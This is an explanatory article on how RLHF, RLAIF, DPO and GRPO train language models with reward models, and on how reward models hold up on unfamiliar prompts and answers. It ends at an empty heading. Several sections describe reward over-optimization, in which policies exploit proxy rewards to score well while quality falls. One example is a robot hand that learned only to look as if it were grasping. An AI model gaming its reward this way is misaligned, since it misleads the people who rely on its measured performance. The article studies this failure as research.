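# Generative reward models: combining human and AI preference feedback, and how well the result holds on unfamiliar data

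## What do RLHF and RLAIF do, and what is a reward model?

A generative reward model is a language model that compares two answers to the same prompt and writes which is better. Developers use its judgments to train other language models. It combines two older techniques. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers and their choices guide the training; in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model makes the comparisons instead. Researchers call the model being trained to answer users the policy. Most versions of both techniques also use a reward model, which learns to predict which answers people prefer and then grades the policy's output.

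Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text from the internet, but predicting text well doesn't make a model a good assistant. Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book gives an example using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with what looks like fragments of web pages about the year 2006. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training of the kind described here, answered in two sentences and stopped. Comparisons matter because most people can pick out the better kind of answer when they see both, even though few could write a formula for it.

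### RLHF in three steps

The standard RLHF recipe dates from 2022, when OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into the InstructGPT models (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

The first step is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts and good answers to them, then train the pretrained model to reproduce those answers token by token. The resulting model can respond to questions in the form of an answer, and the later steps start from it.

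The next step is reward modelling. The fine-tuned model writes two or more answers to each prompt, and people mark the one they prefer. A preference pair consists of one prompt, two answers and a label saying which is preferred, so four answers to one prompt yield six pairs. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, on these pairs to predict which answer people will prefer.

In the third step, reinforcement learning, the policy generates answers to prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that the tokens in high-scoring answers become more likely. The reward model replaces the labelers at this stage, so no person reads the answers. Because it is an imperfect substitute, a policy that trains against it for long enough can produce text that scores well but reads badly. This failure is called over-optimization.

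Developers guard against this with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, take an answer that the policy writes, divide the probability the policy gives that answer by the probability the starting model gives it, take the logarithm, and average over many answers. The result is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the policy favours answers that the starting model would seldom have written. Training then maximises

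E( r(x, y) ) − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

where x is a prompt, y is the policy's answer, r is the reward model's score, π is the policy, π₀ is a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model, and E stands for the average over prompts and answers. Developers choose the number β. Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy has become ten thousand times as likely to give a certain answer as the starting model was. The logarithm of ten thousand is about 9.2, so that answer carries a penalty of about 0.92 and has to earn at least that much extra reward to be worth the drift.

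### From choices to scores

People supply choices, and the objective above needs numbers. Most reward models cross the gap with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, and that the probability of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the two scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r₁) / ( exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) ) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

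Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If a reward model scores one answer at 1.2 and the other at 0.2, the difference is 1 and the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that a person prefers the first. A difference of 3 gives 0.95, and equal scores give 0.5. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would also give 0.73, because the formula uses only the difference. A single score therefore means little without the score of another answer to the same prompt.

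To train the model, developers minimise the loss

L = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

averaged over all preference pairs, where y⁺ is the answer the person chose and y⁻ the one the person rejected. In the worked case, the loss is 0.31 if the person did choose the answer with the higher score, and 1.31 if the person chose the other. The strength of the correction also depends on how wrong the prediction was: it is proportional to the probability that the model had given to the rejected answer, 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second.

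In *Lecture 2* of his course, Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature." For example, it cannot represent circular preferences. If people on the whole prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no assignment of a single score to each answer can reproduce the pattern. A model that reads both answers side by side and picks one does not have this restriction, which is one theoretical attraction of generative reward models.

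An ordinary language model ends in a layer that converts its internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. To make a reward model, developers replace that layer with a scalar head, which outputs a single number. The network processes the prompt and one answer together. At the last token, when it has processed the whole text, it produces a vector of perhaps several thousand numbers. The head multiplies each of them by a learned weight, then adds up the results and a learned constant to get the reward. For a vector of 4,096 numbers, the head has 4,097 parameters, compared with billions in the rest of the network. During training, the same network processes the chosen and rejected answers separately, and the loss compares their rewards. Lambert notes that developers typically make only one pass over the preference data because further passes lead to overfitting.

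The product is a scalar reward model, also known as a discriminative one. It gives one number per answer and no reason for it.

### Two shortcuts: DPO and GRPO

Full RLHF is awkward to run because it needs a separate reward model and a loop in which the policy keeps generating new answers for scoring. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs neither. The idea, as Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) summarise it in *Generative Reward Models*, is that the reward model and the best policy are mathematically interchangeable.

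The argument takes a few lines. For any reward function, the policy that maximises the objective with the KL penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ). Solving this for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The Bradley-Terry loss uses the difference between the rewards for two answers to the same prompt, so the last term cancels. The remaining terms are probabilities that can be computed from the policy and its frozen copy. Developers put these into the same loss and train the policy directly on the preference pairs. In effect, training makes the chosen answer's probability, relative to the starting model, higher than the rejected answer's.

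The drawback is that the policy learns from a fixed set of answers and gets no feedback on the new ones it writes as it changes. Mahan and colleagues cite evidence that purely offline training like this may do worse than methods that keep sampling new answers from the policy, and they note that Meta's Llama 3 models combined an online form of DPO with separate reward models.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps the reinforcement learning step but simplifies it. A reward of 0.6 may be excellent for a hard prompt and poor for an easy one, so the algorithm compares each reward with a baseline. Older methods commonly train an extra network to estimate this baseline. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of four answers score 1 and two score 0,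 the first two get +1 and the others get −1, and training makes the policy more likely to produce the first two and less likely to produce the others. The scores may come from a scalar reward model, a language model acting as judge, or an automatic check of the answer.

### When a model supplies the feedback

AI preference labels are produced by a model but have the same form as human ones, so every step so far works the same way with either. Training with AI feedback is called RLAIF, a term from Anthropic's 2022 Constitutional AI work, in which a model judged answers against written principles. Developers can train an ordinary reward model on the AI labels, or they can leave out the reward model and have the judging model score the policy's answers during training.

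The judge in early RLAIF was usually a general-purpose language model with a suitable prompt and no training on preference labels. This is a zero-shot judge, the usual form of LLM-as-a-judge.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) compared human feedback with AI feedback, which the Constitutional AI work had not done. The Google team first released the study in 2023, and its models are long out of date, but it framed the later debate. It covered summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. For each task, the team trained one policy with human labels and another with AI labels on the same datasets of answer pairs. The policies and reward models were all PaLM 2 Extra-Small, while the AI labeler was the much larger PaLM 2 Large.

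To label a pair, the team gave the labeler the text, the two candidate answers and instructions, and in most cases asked it to reason about the candidates first. They then used the probabilities it assigned to the tokens "1" and "2" as a soft label, such as 60% for the first answer and 40% for the second. When the team swapped the two summaries, PaLM 2 Large still preferred the same position in 18% of cases, and PaLM 2 Extra-Small in 56%. Because of this position bias, the team ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

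Human raters then compared the finished policies with each other and with the supervised fine-tuned model from which they started. They preferred the first-named policy at these rates:

| Comparison | Summarisation | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF against the fine-tuned model | 71% | 63% |
| RLHF against the fine-tuned model | 73% | 64% |
| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 52% |
| Direct RLAIF against the fine-tuned model | 74% | 66% |

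None of the differences between RLAIF and RLHF in the table is statistically significant. RLAIF did better on harmless dialogue, where raters judged 88% of its answers harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the fine-tuned model.

Some of the gains may be due to length, because both trained policies wrote longer summaries than the fine-tuned model, and raters tend to prefer longer summaries. Lee and colleagues estimated that at equal length, the summarisation win rates would have fallen from 71% to 59% and from 73% to 61%, losing more than half of their margin over 50%. Human and AI feedback still performed about equally well after this correction.

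The direct variant in the last row works without a reward model. The labeler rates each new answer from 1 to 10, the system weights each possible rating by the probability the labeler gives it, and the average, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, becomes the reward. An even split between 7 and 8 would count as 7.5 before rescaling. The team tried this because reward models go stale. They learn from answers the starting model wrote, and the policy's answers look less like those as training proceeds. For this experiment the team used PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the labeler. On summarisation, raters preferred the direct policy 60% of the time to one trained through a reward model with the same labeler. On helpful dialogue, the labeler and the starting policy were the same model, and the policy still improved.

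One result suggests that a reward model that predicts human choices more accurately does not necessarily train a better policy. On held-out human labels for helpful dialogue, the reward model trained on human feedback picked the preferred answer 76.0% of the time and the one trained on AI feedback 67.8%, but raters judged the two resulting policies equally good. Combining the two kinds of label did not help either. A summarisation policy trained on both beat the fine-tuned model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, a difference that could be noise.

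### What cheap labels cost

AI labels are much cheaper than human labels, so if they trained policies just as well, there would be little reason to pay people. Lee and colleagues estimated that, at 2023 prices, an AI label cost about $0.06 and a human label $0.67, excluding the cost of recruiting and training annotators. The gap has since widened. In *Lecture 7*, a set of slides from May 2026 or later, Lambert estimates that one piece of human preference data costs $1 to $10 or more, while AI feedback costs less than $0.01. These are one practitioner's rough figures, but they imply a ratio of at least a hundred to one. Lambert also says AI feedback became the default after early debate about whether it worked.

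Yet he reports that leading developers still treat their human preference data as a competitive asset. If the aim is a policy that people prefer, human labels are valuable because they record people's preferences directly, though with noise, whereas a zero-shot judge guesses at them. Lambert passes on a rule of thumb from the early arguments over RLAIF that human data is noisier but less biased than AI data. Random errors partly cancel over thousands of labels, but the policy learns any systematic preference, such as one for confident prose.

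On ordinary data, AI judgments match human preferences more closely in some tests than in others. Mahan and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Zheng and colleagues that strong models agree with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as experts agree with each other. In the Google study, the best prompts for PaLM 2 Large reached 78.0% agreement with human labels on summarisation, where earlier work had put agreement between people at 73–77%. On helpful dialogue, the best figure was 69.1%, below the 76.0% reached by a far smaller reward model trained on human labels, though the two numbers come from different samples of the data.

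When two answers in an ordinary preference dataset are about equally good, a disagreement between judge and labeler may be a matter of taste rather than an error by the judge. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other does not. Two expert annotators agreed 94% of the time on a sample of 80 pairs. The team took 100 natural pairs from existing preference datasets and cleaned them up. The other 319 are adversarial, meaning that the wrong answer is the more attractive one. To make many of these, the team found a similar but different instruction and paired a polished response to it with a plainer response to the original.

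With a plain prompt, GPT-4 picked the correct answer in 93.5% of the natural pairs and 73.1% of the adversarial ones. Better prompts, which included explicit rules and had the model first draft its own answer and criteria, raised its score on the adversarial pairs to 82.8%. With the rules in place, asking GPT-4 to reason before giving its verdict unexpectedly lowered that score from 80.8% to 76.6%. Zeng and colleagues observed that the written reasoning often favored the superficially better answer even more strongly. In the Google study, by contrast, reasoning had generally made the labeler agree slightly more with human choices.

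These results show that a zero-shot judge can mistake polish for quality. They are weaker evidence that it departs from human preferences, for two reasons. The team kept only adversarial candidates on which most of a panel of ChatGPT judgments failed to pick the right answer, so the set is a poor guide to how often such cases occur in practice. The right answers also reflect the careful judgment of experts, and hurried labelers might make the same mistake.

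Zeng and colleagues also tested two reward models from AlpacaFarm, a research toolkit for learning from feedback, on the same LLMBar pairs. The one trained on human labels was right on 70.0% of the natural pairs but only 38.0% of the adversarial ones, well below chance. The one trained on AI labels scored 68.0% and 31.1%. GPT-4 was probably a much more capable model than either, so comparing its scores with theirs cannot isolate the effect of the labels. Still, training on human labels did not enable that reward model to pick the better answer reliably when the worse one looked more appealing.

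## How do preference-training methods compare on unfamiliar prompts, and why does it matter?

The AlpacaFarm reward models that did badly on LLMBar's adversarial pairs were trained on ordinary pairs. Developers face the same problem on a larger scale, because they train a reward model on one collection of prompts, answers and labels and then use it to score answers from outside that collection. Data from the same source as the training data are called in-distribution, and all other data are called out-of-distribution.

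The prompts may change between training and use, as when a reward model trained on everyday chat has to score computer code. The answers may also change while the prompts stay the same, because a different model writes them. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, call these prompt shift and response shift. RLHF always brings some response shift, since every update changes the policy while the reward model stays fixed.

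The people judging the answers may also differ between training and use. A developer might pay contractors to compare answers and then release the policy to doctors, schoolchildren or people in another country, who would have chosen differently. The reward model could then predict the contractors' choices perfectly and still be wrong about what users prefer, and more labels from the same contractors would not help.

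Most tests combine these changes. Researchers commonly train on one public preference dataset and test on another. The two usually differ in their prompts, the models that wrote the answers, and the people or models that chose between those answers, so researchers can't tell from a drop in accuracy which difference caused it.

### A familiar test set can pick the wrong model

Suppose reward model A picks the preferred answer in 94% of familiar pairs but only 50% of unfamiliar ones, no better than a coin toss, while reward model B manages 90% and 80%. If a fraction u of the pairs in actual use is unfamiliar, the overall accuracies in per cent are

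A: 94 − 44u

B: 90 − 10u

B is the better choice once unfamiliar pairs exceed about 12% of use. In general, the break-even fraction is A's lead on familiar pairs divided by the sum of that lead and B's lead on unfamiliar pairs, here 4 / (4 + 30). A leads by 91.8% to 89.5% when unfamiliar pairs make up 5% of use, and B leads by 87.0% to 80.8% when they make up 30%. A ranks first on a test set made only of familiar pairs, whatever the mix in use.

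*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes the training of a family of reasoning models, reports that prompts unfamiliar to the reward model often made RLHF unstable or made it collapse, because the rewards became inaccurate or misleading. The developers therefore took their RLHF prompts from the reward model's own preference dataset. They also left out mathematics and competitive programming, where automatic checks give more reliable rewards. In early experiments, keeping the mathematics prompts had lowered the policy's score on AIME25, a competition mathematics benchmark, by 2%. The restriction keeps the rewards dependable, but RLHF never trains the policy on the kinds of prompt it excludes.

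### What happens as the policy drifts

Measuring the damage that response shift does during training requires trusted scores for a very large number of new answers, which would be expensive to get from people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model instead. They treated the scores of the 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT work as the truth and called it the gold reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and held back a tenth of these for testing. They then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on the remaining labels in place of human ones. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. For the main experiments, the team optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score.

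They did this with reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty in most runs, and with best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. This doesn't change the policy itself, but it still moves the distribution of answers away from the starting policy's. The KL divergence between the two distributions is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for the best of 16 answers, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10 for the best of 60,000.

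The proxy score kept climbing with either method. The gold score climbed at first, flattened and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence and R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, two simple curves describe the pattern:

best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between proxies. Roughly, α sets how quickly real quality improves, and β sets how quickly further optimisation reduces that improvement.

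The curves imply a best distance at which to stop optimizing. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the peak is at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, and the gain is 1.25. Halving β to 0.1 doubles both the distance to the peak and the gain there. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. A developer who tracks only the proxy score can't tell when the gold score starts to fall.

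The team chose these formulas by trial, which is normally a reason for caution. But they settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 before running the experiment up to n = 60,000, and it still predicted the gold scores well. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable near the starting policy, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in quality to answers outside the proxy's training distribution, because random error in the proxy cannot explain it. If the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent noise, some answers would score highly by luck, so quality would rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it would still rise. If the noise and the gold score varied equally, half of any rise in the proxy score would be real. Now suppose longer answers are always better in the training data. The proxy learns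 to reward length, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers past the point where length helps. This explanation fits the curves, although the experiments did not isolate it from other possible causes.

Larger proxies held up better. In the reinforcement learning runs, α was nearly the same for every proxy, while β fell steadily as the proxies grew, so size helped by slowing the erosion. Three years later, *Nemotron-Cascade* reported a similar result at a much larger scale, with reward models of around 72 billion parameters being more robust to unfamiliar answers from the policy.

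More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxy reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as much data for one pass improved results substantially, while four passes over the same data did no better than one. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the effect of dataset size. Without such a law, it is harder to decide how many human labels to buy.

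The KL penalty, one of the usual defences, acted like early stopping. It made training settle sooner but did not raise the gold score reached at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warned that this finding could depend heavily on their settings. Another defence, collecting fresh labels on the policy's current answers and training a new reward model, looked more promising. Gao and colleagues' formula implies that if α and β stay constant from round to round, dividing the same total distance d into k rounds adds β · d · log k to the final gold score, but they did not test this.

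The design doesn't test a change of judge, because the gold model provides both the training labels and the final score. Its errors may also resemble those of the proxies, since they all use the GPT-3 architecture. Gao and colleagues note that real labelers add a further mismatch when they choose options that only appear to match what they want. They cite an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball.

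### Over-optimization without a reward model

DPO over-optimizes even though it has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which put the same probability ratios into different loss functions. For each method and size, they tried seven values of β, here the coefficient that limits drift from the starting model. They then used GPT-4 to compare the resulting summaries with the ones in the dataset.

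Win rates rose and then fell as the policies drifted further. When the limit on drift was loose, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter policies peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data and then got worse with further training. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately. Of the three methods, IPO was the most resistant to this over-optimization. The curve Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, and the quadratic in d they had used for best-of-n fitted about equally well. DPO tends to exaggerate any preference for long answers in its data, but over-optimization persisted when the team corrected for answer length, so length was not the only cause.

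This happens because the DPO loss does not determine the probabilities of answers that were never compared. If a prompt has three possible answers and a person has compared only the first two, preferring the first, the loss depends only on how much training has raised or lowered the probabilities of those two. As the second answer's probability approaches zero, the loss approaches its minimum, wherever the remaining probability goes. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives an example in which a policy minimises the loss with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 for the three answers, even though the starting model never gives the third.

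Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm most associated with RLHF, cannot reach that policy. The KL penalty for an answer that the starting model never gives is infinite, so PPO arrives at probabilities of 1, 0 and 0 instead. Real language models give almost any text some tiny probability, so this example is an extreme case. The example also assumes that the reward model scores the answers sensibly.

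Conflicting labels can have the same effect. If one labeler prefers the first answer, another prefers the second, and the starting model gave the two equal probability, then every policy that keeps them equal minimises the loss, even one that puts nearly all its probability on an answer nobody has compared with anything. To test whether probability shifts to unseen answers in practice, Rafailov and colleagues trained a small neural network on a single preference between two sequences. All three methods moved a substantial share of probability onto sequences absent from the data, while the probability of the two known sequences fell.

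Whether PPO is the better choice in practice depends on the data and on how well developers tune it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews later comparisons and describes DPO as simpler and often strong, but finds that carefully tuned PPO can beat it on harder preference data, especially when the policy benefits from trying new answers during training.

### Why a low test error is not enough

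Developers can't choose a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs and expect a good policy to follow. Suppose a reward model ranks almost all answers correctly but gives one answer in a thousand a hugely inflated score. Such an answer appears in about one test pair in 500, so these errors lower accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. But best-of-16 sampling would return one of these answers for 1.6% of prompts, and best-of-1,000 sampling would do so for 63%.

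Reinforcement learning can make matters worse, even with a KL penalty. As the derivation of DPO showed, the best policy under the penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales. Suppose β is 0.1 and all answers deserve the same score, but the inflated ones score 1 point too high. The inflated answers then become e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times more likely relative to the rest, and their combined probability rises from 0.1% to about 96%. A test set measures average performance on the starting model's answers, but optimisation favours the highest-scoring answers, where scoring errors are especially likely.

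The DPO experiments also suggest that ranking accuracy is a poor guide to policy quality. Rafailov and colleagues used each trained policy as a reward model, using the formula that links the two, and measured how often it ranked held-out pairs correctly. For DPO and SLiC, this accuracy had little or no relation to the policy's win rate. IPO showed a weak positive relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among policies of the same size. Training loss predicted win rate no better. Similarly, in Lee and colleagues' dialogue experiment, training with the less accurate reward model produced an equally good policy.

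Gao and colleagues found some contrary evidence, which they called weak. In their experiments, proxy reward models with the same test loss withstood best-of-1,000 sampling about equally well, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more data. This suggests that test loss is informative for comparing similar reward models that learned from the same judge. It is much less reliable for comparing models that differ in kind, as scalar and generative reward models do.

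### Fine-tuning, best-of-n and RLHF on new prompts

The results so far come from familiar prompts, but Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) tested unfamiliar ones in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They compared three ways of using the same pretrained model, LLaMA 7B: supervised fine-tuning alone, best-of-16 sampling from the fine-tuned model, and RLHF with PPO. LLaMA 7B is now several generations old, but the study is still useful because it separates the stages of RLHF.

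For summarisation, the team fine-tuned on about 120,000 Reddit posts and trained the reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. They tested the policies on new Reddit posts and on news articles. For instruction following, they used the AlpacaFarm models and three sets of prompts. One set came from the same process as the training prompts. AlpacaEval collects instructions from several public datasets. Sequential Instructions, the hardest set, contains requests with several steps that often build on one another. GPT-4 compared every answer with a reference answer, and the team defined the generalisation gap as the win rate on familiar prompts minus the win rate on unfamiliar ones.

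In summarisation, best-of-16 did best, followed by RLHF and then fine-tuning alone, on both Reddit posts and news. All three did worse on news by similar amounts, so RLHF's advantage over fine-tuning alone stayed about the same on unfamiliar prompts.

The reward model transferred well, picking the preferred summary 75.8% of the time for Reddit posts and 71.6% for news articles. Labelers agreed with each other less on the news summaries, which lowers the highest accuracy any model could reach, so the real loss may have been close to zero. Best-of-16 supports this reading because its gap was the same as that of the fine-tuned model it sampled from, and a reward model that had become less reliable should have widened the gap.

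On instruction following, RLHF came first on all three sets, ahead of best-of-16. The generalisation gaps were similar on AlpacaEval, but on Sequential Instructions RLHF's performance fell much less than fine-tuning's. Direct comparisons between the policies also showed a smaller effect on AlpacaEval, where RLHF's win rate against the fine-tuned model was about 3.5 percentage points higher than on familiar prompts. Kirk and colleagues concluded that RLHF's advantage tends to grow as prompts become less familiar, but they called the overall results mixed after accounting for performance on familiar prompts.

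That conclusion rests largely on a single difficult test set, and also on GPT-4's judgments. The team checked that these judgments were a reasonable substitute for human preferences, but RLHF policies tend to write longer answers, and some of their advantage could come from a GPT-4 bias toward length.

RLHF also made the policy's answers more alike. On the summarisation task, the team sampled 16 answers to each of 500 posts and measured how much they varied in wording, meaning and whether they contradicted one another. RLHF answers to the same post varied far less in wording and meaning than the fine-tuned model's, though not in contradictions. Even answers to different posts were slightly more alike. Best-of-16 used the same reward model without making answers to different posts more alike in wording or meaning, so the reward model alone cannot be the cause. Raising the KL penalty, which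 ought to keep the policy closer to the more varied fine-tuned model, reduced quality and diversity.

Uniform answers are a drawback for creative work and make further training harder. GRPO, for instance, learns from differences in reward within a group of answers, and near-identical answers differ little in reward. Later methods recover some of the variety. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a reward for novelty and reports average diversity gains of 18.3% and 14.4% on Reddit summaries for two small Llama models, with a favourable balance between diversity and quality.

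Recent work has weakened the idea that reinforcement learning inherently generalises better than fine-tuning. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) traces much of the apparent weakness of supervised fine-tuning to training data that repeat the same fixed instructions. When the data included varied instructions and written reasoning, fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on the study's decision-making benchmarks. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reaches a compatible theoretical result, that a fine-tuned model performs well on unfamiliar problems if its training data gave enough weight to the solution methods those problems need. Neither paper studies training on human preferences, but they raise the possibility that Kirk and colleagues' fine-tuned models suffered from narrow data as much as from the method.

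Theory also does not guarantee that RLHF will work on all unfamiliar data. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, prove that the gap between a policy's performance on its training sample and on new data is at most proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, so four times as much data would halve the limit. The proof assumes a linear reward model. It also assumes what they call feature coverage, which means roughly that the training data vary in all the respects that matter to the reward. Unfamiliar prompts and answers are the most likely to violate this coverage assumption.

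### The reward model hidden inside DPO

DPO's derivation links every policy to a reward, so any policy trained with DPO also works as a reward model that scores an answer highly if training has made it more likely. Researchers call this an implicit reward model. An explicit reward model instead outputs its score through a scalar head. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, left open how well such policies generalize out of distribution compared with learning from an explicit reward function. Its initial results suggested that DPO policies might do about as well as policies trained with PPO.

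Lin and colleagues compared explicit and implicit reward models on the same data. Starting from three language models with 2 or 7 billion parameters, they trained each reward model on one of three preference datasets and tested it on five others. On familiar pairs, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of comparisons, practically a tie. On unfamiliar pairs, it was more accurate in over 90%, a difference that testing only on familiar data would not have revealed. Across the out-of-distribution settings, the implicit models' accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

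Two smaller experiments with Gemma-2B tested new prompts and new answers separately. In the first, the team trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, with the same group of labelers judging both. In the second, they kept the prompts from UltraFeedback, a large set of AI-labelled comparisons, but had Llama 3 models write new answers, which GPT-4 labelled in the same way as the originals. The explicit model did better in both experiments. Each experiment used the same judges for training and testing, so the result cannot be due to a change in whose preferences counted.

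They then tested whether the difference affects a policy. In iterative DPO, the policy writes new answers, a reward model labels them and DPO trains the policy on the new pairs, after which the cycle repeats. The prompts in this experiment differed from those the reward models had learned from, and the answers changed with every round. AlpacaEval supplied the score, a win rate against GPT-4 that adjusts for length:

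| Reward model that labels the new answers | Starting model | After DPO | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 5.88% | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
| Implicit | 5.88% | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

Training on the explicit model's labels scored 3.77 points higher than ordinary DPO, while training on the implicit model's labels scored 1.04 points higher. The test covered only one small policy on one benchmark, so the size of the difference may not carry over to other models. Still, it is evidence that a reward model's weakness on unfamiliar data can weaken the policy trained on its labels.

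Implicit and explicit reward models can share a starting model, a dataset and a loss function, and differ only in how they compute the score, so it is odd that they perform differently. One popular explanation was that an implicit model must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that a model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them. It tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. After training, the implicit model could not produce a single valid route, yet it told valid routes from invalid ones on new networks 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model.

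Their own explanation concerns words and meanings. Suppose training includes one pair, with chosen answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, and consider what this does to the score of some other answer ȳ. For an explicit model, if training adjusts only the scalar head, the change is proportional to

⟨ h(ȳ), h(y⁺) − h(y⁻) ⟩

where h stands for the vector that the network computes from the prompt and the answer, and the angle brackets multiply two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. The score of ȳ rises if its vector points more towards the chosen answer's than the rejected one's. These vectors largely encode meaning, so an answer that makes the same point in different words tends to gain as well.

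For an implicit model, the change also depends on which tokens the answers have in common. Training on "Yes" as the chosen answer makes "Yes" more likely. Since probabilities must add up to one, some other tokens must become less likely, and these may include "Sure", even though it means the same thing. Razin and colleagues' formula compares every token of ȳ with every token of the training answers, and where two tokens differ, similarity in meaning can lower ȳ's score. In a simplified setting with one-token answers, they prove that an implicit model can rank every training pair correctly and still do no better than chance on tokens that were not in the training answers. Training changes the scores of any two unseen tokens by the same amount, so the model never learns to prefer one over the other.

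A controlled experiment produced a starker failure. The team trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer statements of agreement to statements of disagreement, using four hand-written versions of each. Both kinds of model scored 100% on the original wordings. On paraphrases, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit models scored about 2%, meaning they nearly always preferred the disagreement.

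With ordinary data the effect was smaller, and it did not always favour the explicit model. The team trained six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on either UltraFeedback or RewardMATH, a set of mathematics problems with correct and incorrect solutions. They tested them on familiar pairs, on pairs with similar content in a different form (paraphrases and translations in the case of UltraFeedback), and on new subject areas. Average accuracies were as follows:

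| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Familiar | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | New wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | New subjects (mathematics and code) | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Familiar | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | New form of mathematics data | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | New subjects (chat and code) | 50.5% | 51.7% |

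In the third row, implicit models trained on general chat beat explicit ones on mathematics and code by almost 10 points, so explicit reward models do not always generalise better. By the break-even formula, an implicit model trained on UltraFeedback would be the better choice if more than about 52% of its work were in those new subjects and the rest resembled the training data. Razin and colleagues had predicted that explicit models would have no advantage there, but they do not explain why implicit ones did better. In the last row, both kinds were trained on mathematics alone and scored close to chance on other subjects, a fall as steep as that of the invented reward model A.

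These results narrow the earlier finding but don't overturn it. Lin and colleagues tested mainly chat, instruction following and summarisation, and explicitly left code and reasoning to later work. A French translation of a familiar answer and a computer program both count as "out-of-distribution", but a method that works on one may fail on the other. An average over several unfamiliar datasets therefore depends heavily on which ones the researchers chose.

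Razin and colleagues also tried a simple generative reward model, which asks the language model whether an answer is good and uses the probability of the token "Yes" as the reward. Their main conclusions about explicit models held for it too, which suggests that replacing a scalar head with a one-word verdict does not by itself bring back the sensitivity to wording. This model scores one answer at a time and writes no reasoning, so the finding may not apply to judges that compare two answers or reason before deciding.

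### Human feedback against AI feedback

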